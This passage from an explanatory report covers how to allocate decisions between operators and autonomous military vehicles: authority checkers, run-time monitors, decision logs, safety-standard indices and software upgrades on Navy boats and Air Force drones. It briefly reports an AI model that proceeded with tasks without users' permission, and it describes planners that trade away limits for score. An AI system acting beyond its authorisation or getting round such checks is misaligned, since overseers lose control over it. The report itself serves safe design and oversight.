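In 2005, the Navy's tactical data link carried between 1.5 and 10.71 Mbps over a range of 200 kilometres. At its top rate, it could have carried the video from all four drones. Beyond 200 kilometres, the drones would have needed a satellite, and the military's jam-resistant satellite service carried at most 1.544 Mbps, enough for status messages from all four drones but not for video from even one. A designer today would use current rates, but the video design would still need 11 times as much capacity as the status design.

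The status design moves the job of searching pictures for people onto the drone's computer. A camera that takes ten colour pictures a second at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels produces about 500 Mbps before compression. If the computer draws 60 watts and the drone's motors draw 600, an hour's flying time falls to about 55 minutes. The army also has to buy four of these computers, and their software has to be good enough to replace the operator's judgment.

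The operator could give consent based on a still picture instead of continuous video. Each drone would send one 2-megabit picture when it is ready to release its pallet. Status messages leave 0.744 Mbps free on the satellite link, so a picture would take about three seconds to arrive. If all four drones sent pictures at once, the last one would arrive after about 11 seconds and might be out of date. An allocation table would have the same entry for live video and still pictures ("system proposes, operator approves"), so the requirements also need to specify what the operator sees.

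This trade-off applies to each function separately. In 2005, an operator could use one keystroke to have a Global Hawk taxi, take off, fly its mission and land. The aircraft still needed a lot of bandwidth because people on the ground interpreted its images. Its data link for images offered rates of up to 274 Mbps, but only the slowest rate, 10.71 Mbps, was secure.

### The main parts of the software

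The National Research Council divided an autonomous vehicle's main functions into five parts. The allocation affects each of them, as the mine-search boat shows.

| Part | What it does | Effect of the boat's allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Works out a sequence of actions and revises it | The planner has to run on board, because the boat may change its pattern without a link |
| Perception | Builds a picture of the surroundings from sensor data | It has to recognise vessels well enough to avoid them, but only has to mark possible mines |
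| Monitoring | Detects faults in the vehicle | It has to recognise an engine fault reliably, because the boat may then turn back by itself |
| Networking | Manages links and shares information with other vehicles | It has to send each new pattern to the people and boats that need it |
| Operator interface | Lets people set goals and limits, and authorise actions | It has to show which approvals are pending and when each delegation lapses |

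A requirement that delegates replanning should include a time limit for producing the new plan, because the delegation is of little use if the planner is too slow. The council noted that planners like the one NASA flew on its Deep Space One probe could take hours to produce a large plan unless engineers added hand-written shortcuts.

Once the planner has chosen an action, lower-level software such as an autopilot carries it out. In the council's description, people authorise actions through the operator interface. When the link is down, none of the five parts checks whether the boat still has authority for what the planner proposes. A system with delegated decisions needs a component to make this check and a log of the results.

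### Checking authority

An authority checker is a small program that sits between the planner and the equipment that carries out its commands. It stores each delegation as data, including who granted it, its limits and when it lapses. When the planner proposes an action, the checker takes these steps:

1. It finds the delegation that covers this kind of action.
2. It reads the clock, the boat's position and any other conditions in the delegation.
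3. It compares the proposed action with the limits.
4. It passes the action on, blocks it or asks a person to approve it.
5. It records the result.

Some invented proposals show how this would work on the boat.

| Proposal | What the checker finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New pattern inside the channel, two hours after launch | The authority is valid and the tidal current is only 1.1 knots | It passes the pattern on |
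| The same pattern, six hours and ten minutes after launch | The authority has lapsed | It blocks the pattern and sends the boat to the waiting point |
| A shortcut 40 metres outside the channel | The route leaves the assigned area | It asks the team leader |
| Arm the charge beside contact 17 | The mission commander approved contact 16 | It blocks the command |

The checker needs enough detail to evaluate a proposal. If the planner sends only "follow route 12", the checker can't determine whether the route leaves the channel, so the planner has to send every waypoint. The checker also has to track what the boat is already doing so that it can block forbidden combinations, such as dimming the lights while holding position in the channel at night.

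Only people should be able to change the stored delegations. The checker can require a digital signature that shows who granted each one, and the designers can build the planner so that it can't edit the list. A team leader can't withdraw a delegation while the boat is out of contact, so every delegation needs an expiry time that the boat can apply by itself.

A separate checker with its own copy of the boundary can catch violations that the planner misses or allows, though putting all the limits inside the planner would be simpler. A planner searches for the plan with the best score, and some planners treat a limit as just another penalty in that score. If leaving the channel loses 100 points and a shortcut gains 120, such a planner will take the shortcut. Even a planner that treats the boundary as absolute may misread the chart, and the same error that produces a bad route will then make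 that route appear permitted. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved an AI model that had gone ahead with tasks in internal tests without asking users' permission, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

A separate checker is also easier to test. Engineers can examine a checker with a few thousand lines of code much more thoroughly than a planner with several hundred thousand, and they can keep the checker when they replace the planner.

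The planner still needs the limits as input, or it may keep proposing the same forbidden shortcut. The checker should return a reason for each rejection. After several rejections in a row, the boat should go back to its last approved plan and alert the operator.

The arrangement fails if the planner can reach the equipment without going through the checker. On the boat, power for arming a charge should pass through a switch that only the checker can close, and testers should try to arm a charge by sending the command straight from the planner. The designers also have to decide what happens if the checker crashes. Arming should then become impossible, but a rule that blocks everything would be dangerous because the boat should still be able to steer away from a ferry.

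### Run-time assurance

A boat can leave the channel while following a plan that the checker has approved. Its steering software may overshoot a turn, for example, or the tide may push it sideways. Run-time assurance deals with this by using a simple, trusted monitor to override a complex function that is about to break a limit. For the channel boundary, it could work like this:

1. Twice a second, the monitor reads the boat's position and speed, preferably from sensors that the planner doesn't use.
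2. It calculates how far the boat would travel towards the boundary before it could stop.
3. If the boat would stop in time, the normal software keeps control.
4. If not, the monitor cuts off the normal software and starts a simple backup that brings the boat to a halt.
5. When the boat is safe, the monitor returns control to the normal software or waits for the operator, as the requirements specify.

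The calculation in the second step gives the distance from the boundary at which the monitor has to act:

margin = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) + position error

Suppose the boat heads for the boundary at 4 metres per second. It takes 2.5 seconds to react, then slows by 0.2 metres per second every second, and its position estimate is accurate to within 10 metres. The margin is 4 × 2.5 + 16 ÷ 0.4 + 10 = 60 metres. If the search strips run across the channel, the boat must stay at least 60 metres from either side at that speed. At 1 metre per second the margin is only 15 metres, so the planner should slow the boat towards the end of each strip.

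The backup needs as much thought as the monitor. If a boat stops, its towed sonar may sink to the seabed. Turning away at low speed might be better, and the designers would then have to base the margin on the turning distance.

Run-time assurance can enforce only what the monitor can measure. Position, speed and time are fairly easy to measure, but to tell whether a sonar contact is a mine, the monitor would need software at least as good as the software it was checking. A rule against dropping a pallet on a person has the same problem. The soldiers' beacon avoids this because the drone only has to detect a signal, but the drone then relies on the soldiers to check properly for people.

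Measurements can also be wrong. If an enemy transmits false satellite-navigation signals, the monitor will enforce a boundary in the wrong place. One defence is to predict the boat's position from its speed and heading, and compare the prediction with the measurement. The National Research Council used the term "analytical redundancy" for the general technique of using mathematical models to estimate what a sensor should read. In 2005, crewed systems used this technique, but autonomous vehicles seldom did.

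Two limits may conflict. The boat's requirements allow it to cross the boundary if that is the only way to avoid a collision, for example with a ferry. A boundary monitor that didn't account for this exception would turn the boat back into the ferry's path. Even if each limit's monitor passes its own test, the two could still cause an accident, so testers have to run them together.

### The decision log

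The checker and the monitor should write the log, not the planner, because a planner that had misread the chart would wrongly record that it had stayed inside the channel. Each entry needs the time, the proposed action, the delegation that applied, the measurements behind the result, and the software version.

Storage is unlikely to be a problem, since two 500-byte entries a second come to about 22 megabytes over six hours. But the log may be lost if the boat sinks, so the boat should send the most important entries, such as refusals and overrides, while it has a link.

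Tracking what the checker blocks is useful even when nothing goes wrong. If it blocks the same detour on 40 nights, the team leader may have drawn the search area too tightly. If it never blocks anything, the planner may be very good or the checker may be broken. The crew can test the checker by sending it a forbidden proposal before each trip.

### Delegation and safety effort

In US programs, delegating a decision to software can also increase the safety work engineers have to do on that software. The Pentagon's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, treats software differently from hardware because engineers can't use historical data to work out how likely a software function is to fail. They instead assess how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has.

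In *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation on the standard, Smith (2012) divided the process into four steps. Engineers start with a known hazard and decide which of five control categories the software belongs to. They look up the category and the severity of the harm in a table, which gives a "criticality index" from 1 to 5. Finally, they check whether the program has done the work required for that index.

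| Software's control over hazardous equipment | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nothing else can detect a problem and step in to prevent it | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safety mechanisms have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant: someone or something else has to complete the command, with several independent protections | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
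| 4. Influential: it informs operators, who need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Catastrophic harm includes a death or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical harm includes injuries that could hospitalise three or more people. An index of 1 requires the program to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. An index of 2 drops the analysis of the code, and an index of 3 also drops the analysis of the design. An index of 4 requires only safety testing, and an index of 5 requires no safety work beyond the assessment.

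The release of a supply drone's pallet could kill someone, so its severity is catastrophic. Consider two allocations:

- **Management by exception:** the drone releases the pallet unless the operator vetoes it, but the veto arrives five seconds too late. Nothing can intervene, so the software is in category 1 and has an index of 1.
- **Management by consent:** the release stays locked until the operator approves it, and separate circuits check for the approval and the beacon. If these protections cover every hazardous condition, the software is in category 3 and has an index of 2.

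Requiring consent therefore removes the requirement to analyse the code. Speeding up the veto would not, even if it moved the software to category 2, because the index for catastrophic harm would still be 1. An approval button alone probably wouldn't qualify the software for category 3. If the same software reads the button and opens the release, a single bug could drop the pallet without approval.

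Requiring an operator's consent also makes the display more important, because an operator who sees an old picture labelled as live may approve a drop onto a person. The standard's categories cover display software too, so a buyer can't avoid safety work by giving the decision to a person.

A program may skip the required work, but it must record the resulting risk. If the index is 1, the software's contribution to risk counts as high, and the program manager must either fund the work or prepare a formal assessment for someone to accept that risk. A user representative must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

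The standard gives designers a reason to put a monitor outside the planner. Suppose a steering error by the planner could put several people in hospital but is unlikely to kill anyone, so the harm is critical. If nothing can correct the planner, its index is 1. Adding an independent monitor that has time to act could lower the index to 2, and the program would then not have to analyse the planner's large body of code. The monitor would need careful analysis instead, but it is much smaller.

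*MIL-STD-882E* also ranks ways to reduce a risk. Removing the hazard through design comes first, followed by design changes that make it less severe or less likely, engineered safety features, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures and training. Programs should avoid relying on signs, procedures and training alone when the harm could be critical or catastrophic. A release that stays locked unless there is a beacon signal therefore ranks above an alarm prompting the operator to use the veto.

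The table above follows the standard's 2012 text. The most recent edition is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in a Pentagon presentation, *MIL-STD-882E*, that this change added material on reducing harm to civilians and that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. Officials could still revise the standard, cancel it or adopt a non-government one, and would issue a new edition, 882F, only if they approved a revision. A contract should therefore name the edition it uses.

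The index determines how closely a program examines its software but gives little guidance on what to build. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), which proposes applying a road-vehicle safety standard to military systems, notes that the military standard does little to define specific ways to reduce risks at each level.

Software that learns from data is a harder problem. A slide in *Adpated Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a webinar from DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, warned that current safety requirements were "likely not adapted to AI-enabled systems". A neural network's code may be short and correct, but its behaviour depends on the numbers it acquired in training, and an analyst can't tell from reading them which oil drums it will mistake for mines. A conventional monitor can keep a boat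 steered by a neural network inside the channel, but no such monitor can tell whether a network has missed a mine, so the navy has to rely on tests with recordings and on the operator who looks at the unmarked pictures.

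## Providing for later changes in autonomy

A navy may keep a mine-search boat for 20 years, and the first allocation of decisions is unlikely to suit it for that long. Software improves, missions change, and operators find that they always approve certain kinds of proposals from the boat. A buyer can prepare with growth provisions, which are capacity, interfaces or contract rights included at the start so that engineers can extend the system later.

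In 2005 the National Research Council recommended that the architecture of every new autonomous vehicle allow its autonomy to be increased in the field, through replacement modules or new software. It warned that designers who left autonomy out of their early trade-off studies limited how much they could add later.

A requirement to leave room for "more autonomy" is too vague to test, so designers need to know which decisions might later pass from people to the system. The Defense Science Board thought its 2012 framework could help designers assess how much flexibility and growth the software should accommodate. The Board didn't describe a procedure, but designers could go through the allocation table and ask which entries might change during the vehicle's life.

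On the mine-search boat, the mission commander will probably always decide whether to open the channel, so this entry needs no provision for change. The operator currently steers in harbour, but software might take over one day and would then need cameras that can pick out small craft at close range. The navy can provide a place on the mast, a power supply and a data connector now, and buy the cameras later if they are needed.

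Provisions cost money even if nobody uses them. Suppose a larger processor adds $8,000 to the price of each of 50 boats, or $400,000 in total, while fitting it later would cost $60,000 per boat, or $3 million. The larger processor is worth buying now if the chance of needing it is above about 13 percent (0.4 ÷ 3). This calculation ignores interest and the weeks each boat would spend in a workshop.

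### Buying the software separately

The Defense Science Board advised the services to buy autonomy software separately from the vehicle, so that the software would stop being an afterthought to the hardware. The board proposed that a government program create a software package with an open architecture, meaning one with published interfaces that allow a buyer to replace a part without relying on the original supplier. The government would own the package and give it to the company building the vehicle. Any contractor, laboratory or agency could modify it later.

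For programs that still bought everything together, the task force said contracts should at least give the government full ownership of the autonomy software, including the source code and all the documentation another company would need to upgrade it. Many systems in service in 2012 had been bought without such terms, which left the government dependent on the original contractor for every upgrade. For these systems, the task force suggested negotiating for the software rights or redesigning the software so that it no longer depended on one vehicle.

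Those terms are not enough for software that learns from data. Lugo and Davis pointed out that the data used to train and evaluate an AI system shape its performance, so their quality, origin and licensing matter to a buyer, as does the code. A navy might own its mine-detection software but not the sonar images used to train it. To retrain the software for a muddier seabed, the navy would have to collect new images or pay the supplier for the old ones.

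### Five provisions

The figures in the table are invented.

| Provision | What it is for | Example for the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Spare computing and power | Running larger or additional programs | At delivery, the busiest test uses no more than half of the processor's capacity, and 60 watts of electrical power remain free |
| Sensor and message interfaces | Adding a sensor, command or warning | The boat has two unused sensor connectors, and a published message format with version numbers and room for new commands |
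| Data rights | Letting another company change or retrain the software | The navy may use, change and share the source code, documentation and training data |
| Recorded data | Judging whether to delegate more, and trying new software on past events | The boat keeps its engine and sonar readings, every proposal it makes, and the operator's answers with their times |
| Test environments | Repeating old tests and staging rare events | The supplier delivers a simulator that runs the boat's actual software and accepts other companies' programs |

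### One upgrade

The boat can propose breaking off a search but needs the operator's approval to do it. Suppose that after five years each operator supervises three boats and often answers late, so the navy considers moving to management by exception for engine faults only. If the engine had a fault, the boat would head home after 60 seconds unless the operator stopped it. The rest of the allocation table would stay the same.

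The navy first looks at its recordings of 1,000 trips. The boats proposed breaking off a trip because of an engine fault 60 times, and mechanics later found a real fault in 20 of those cases. Operators approved all 20 of those proposals, after six minutes on average. They also approved 4 of the 40 false alarms and rejected the other 36.

In a trial of the new arrangement, one veto in four arrives too late, so the boats would abandon another nine good searches (36 × 0.25) in every 1,000 trips. Turning back about five minutes sooner with a failing engine does not justify that loss. The navy hires a second company to write better fault-detection software, which produces only 8 false alarms on the same recordings and still catches all 20 faults. If operators respond as before, the boats would abandon about three good searches per 1,000 trips, fewer than under the old arrangement.

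The new software needs 30 percent of the processor's capacity, which fits easily if half is free. If the supplier had delivered a boat that already used 85 percent, the total would be 115 percent, and the planner might miss its time limit whenever the fault detector was busy.

Without data rights, the project would have stopped earlier. The second company couldn't have changed the boat's software, and the navy would have had to pay whatever the original supplier asked, if that supplier was still in business.

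Incomplete recordings would have been more dangerous, because the navy might not have noticed the gap. If the boats had saved only the occasions when they turned back, the log would contain 24 events, 20 of them with real faults. The old detector would appear to be right 83 percent of the time, when the true figure was 33 percent. The navy might then have let the boats turn back by themselves without improving the detector.

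The message interface also has to change, because the operator's console needs a countdown and a stop button. On the old console, ignoring a proposal meant refusing it. If the navy updates a boat but not the console, an operator who ignores a proposal will expect the boat to keep searching, but it will head for home. Version numbers in the messages can prevent this if the boat keeps waiting for consent until the console confirms that it can display the countdown.

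Without a simulator, testers would have to damage engines at sea or wait for them to fail. At 20 real faults per 1,000 trips, it would take about 3,000 trips to see 60 faults.

### Exchangeable software on Air Force drones

The US Air Force has tried some of these provisions on its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The drones use the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard that separates two kinds of software. Flight autonomy handles basic flying and keeps the aircraft safe, while mission autonomy determines how to carry out a pilot's directions. Any mission software that follows the standard is supposed to work on any aircraft that follows it.

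The Air Force tested the standard on two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. In February 2026, the YFQ-42A flew with mission software from Collins Aerospace and followed commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* stated that flight tests of Shield AI's software had started on the YFQ-44A, but an Anduril executive told reporters that the company looked forward to flying the software "very soon".

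*Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the YFQ-44A used two mission software packages in one flight on 24 February. Shield AI's Hivemind completed a series of test tasks, then Anduril's own Lattice software took over in the air and completed the same tasks.

This was a real exchange of software between suppliers, which the Defense Science Board had wanted 14 years earlier. But both packages ran on the same aircraft, and the aircraft's manufacturer supplied one of them. A harder test would be to move one package from Anduril's aircraft to General Atomics'. The exchange also didn't change the human role, so it is evidence that the Air Force can replace mission software, but only indirect evidence that the Air Force can safely delegate more to that software.

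The Air Force then bought the software separately from the aircraft. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, six companies will compete to supply mission autonomy over six years, and all must continuously comply with A-GRA. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI received the first production options. The Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier for the first batch of aircraft by summer 2027 but can still license software from any of the six.

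A licence gives the Air Force fewer rights than the ownership that the Defense Science Board recommended. The Air Force owns the standard, so it can change suppliers, but the announcement doesn't mention source code or a right to have one company modify another's work. If the Air Force wanted a change as small as the boat's 60-second countdown, it might have to ask the supplier or replace the whole package. Competition should make suppliers more willing to help, and the Air Force will pay the full licence fee only for software that meets operators' needs.

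A later test changed who directs the aircraft. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reported in October that the Air Force had demonstrated tactical control of the YFQ-44A from an F-22 fighter in flight. The F-22 has one seat, so its pilot has to direct the drone while flying the fighter. Response times measured with an operator on the ground won't apply to that pilot, even if the drone's software is identical.

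### The Navy's common architecture

The Navy has pursued similar aims at sea for years. The Defense Science Board's 2012 list of open software projects included one at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, in which the government owned the code for underwater vehicles and paid companies to develop it. Another project, a control station for different types of vehicle, was already in use with the uncrewed boats of the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship.

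Seapower's *Navy Implements New Process to Standardize Development of Autonomous Unmanned Systems* describes a broader effort, in which the Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture standardises the interfaces of autonomy software and a related project standardises how people plan missions and control vehicles. The Navy also planned automated tools for building and testing software, a laboratory for integrating it, and shared data for developing AI. Pete Small, who managed the Navy's unmanned maritime programs, said these vehicles had to be upgradeable "from day one".

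The plan covers interfaces, data and test environments, but Seapower's short account does not mention spare computing capacity or who owns the code. It also does not report that the Navy had replaced one supplier's software with another's on any vehicle. The Air Force's February flight is therefore much stronger evidence that a common architecture works in practice.

### Retesting a wider delegation

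The mine-search boat passed its original tests by waiting for approval before it broke off a search. Those results do not show whether an operator can stop it within 60 seconds. Testers need to examine the new arrangement and anything it might have affected.

| What to retest | Why | Test for the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Stopping an action is a different task from approving it | Operators with three boats each try to stop needless returns before the countdown ends |
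| Fault detection | An operator may no longer catch a false alarm in time | The new software runs on recordings that its developers haven't seen |
| Failed messages | Silence now lets the boat act | Testers block the alert, and the boat doesn't start its countdown |
| Other functions | They share a processor with the new software | Testers repeat the route-change tests with the fault detector running |
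| Other boats and people | They have to respond to the boat's decision | One boat turns back, and the team leader has to reassign its unfinished strips |

The Defense Science Board was particularly concerned about cases in which one autonomous system's decision affects another's. It wanted testers to predict the decisions a system might make, then collect enough data during the test to check those predictions. It also wanted the predictions to include how the system would react if a part failed, and testers to state how uncertain the predictions were.

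Wider delegation can also make outdoor testing harder. In 2012 US test ranges usually kept an unmanned system safe by confining it to a scripted path. If it left the path, safety staff often aborted the test, and in many cases the termination system damaged or destroyed the vehicle. This practice is a serious obstacle to testing a vehicle that is allowed to choose its own path. The task force noted that, for long-range missiles, ranges had had some success with a different approach based on the risk of harm.

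The Pentagon has since issued a general instruction on testing (2020) and guidance on testing AI (2024). Directive 3000.09 also requires testers to check that a weapon's critical safety features still work after changes to the weapon. But Lugo and Davis found weak or missing direction on when to retrain a model, how to trace its behaviour to its data, and how to manage drift, the decline in performance that can follow when surroundings change. A program office should therefore list its own triggers for retesting. For the boat, these might be a new model or new training data, a different sensor, unfamiliar waters, and any change in the allocation table. The list should also include a new processor, because an AI program's accuracy and speed can vary with the hardware.

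Separating mission software from flight software should reduce retesting. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it allows frequent updates to the Air Force's drones without putting their basic safety at risk, but that safety still depends on the flight software working correctly. The magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reported that a YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026 because its autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Although the fault wasn't in the exchangeable mission software, the crash stopped YFQ-42A flight tests for six weeks, until General Atomics had updated the software and conducted a safety review with the Air Force.

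A shared standard doesn't remove the need to test each aircraft either. Before the YFQ-44A fired its first missile, the Air Force flew it with inert weapons to check its handling. The Air Force then used simulation to check that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Rogoway's (2026) *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* reports that the YFQ-42A went through much the same steps before its first shot in November.

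### Losing control one update at a time

Provisions that make upgrades easy could let human control shrink without anyone deciding that it should. The U.S. Air Force said it emphasised keeping human oversight of weapon release in the first missile test, in July 2026. An official quoted by ExecutiveGov said that the drones could carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". Program officials stressed that the aircraft was not designed to fire on its own. Software updates could gradually widen the parameters that pilots can set. Directive 3000.09 generally requires a senior review if a weapon gains an autonomous mode, but smaller changes may not require one.

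Payment could add to the pressure, because the Air Force will base what it pays for mission software partly on combat performance and operators' feedback. A supplier might therefore earn more by removing a human approval that slows the aircraft down, unless the Air Force's measure of performance includes whether people kept control.

The best safeguard is to require a separate approval for each change of allocation. The contract can prohibit software updates from altering the signed delegations in the boat's authority checker. A supplier could then deliver software that can break off a search by itself, but the boat would keep asking for consent until the right person had signed a new delegation.

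Reviewers should compare each change with the last approved arrangement, not with the previous software version. Suppose the navy requires approval only for cuts of more than 10 percent in the time an operator has to stop the boat. Five updates that each cut the time by 10 percent would reduce it from 60 seconds to about 35 without any approval. If each update were compared with the approved 60 seconds, the second would need approval, because it would leave 48.6 seconds, 19 percent less.

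Human control can also shrink while the allocation table stays the same. If each operator takes on five boats instead of three, or a new display makes the countdown harder to notice, the operator still has the same veto but will less often use it in time. The approval should therefore cover measured results, such as the share of vetoes that arrive in time, and lapse if they get worse.

If every software release needed a commander's signature, commanders would soon sign without reading, and most releases don't affect the human role. The mine-search boat had one upgrade in five years that widened its authority, and a commander can reasonably spend a morning reviewing it. Returning to consent should need no approval, so that an operator who distrusts the new fault detector can do it immediately.

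The navy can restore the old arrangement only while it has enough operators to answer the boats' proposals. If it cuts operators because the boats now turn back by themselves, it can't switch back the next night. The person who approves the upgrade should therefore also have to approve the staff cut.
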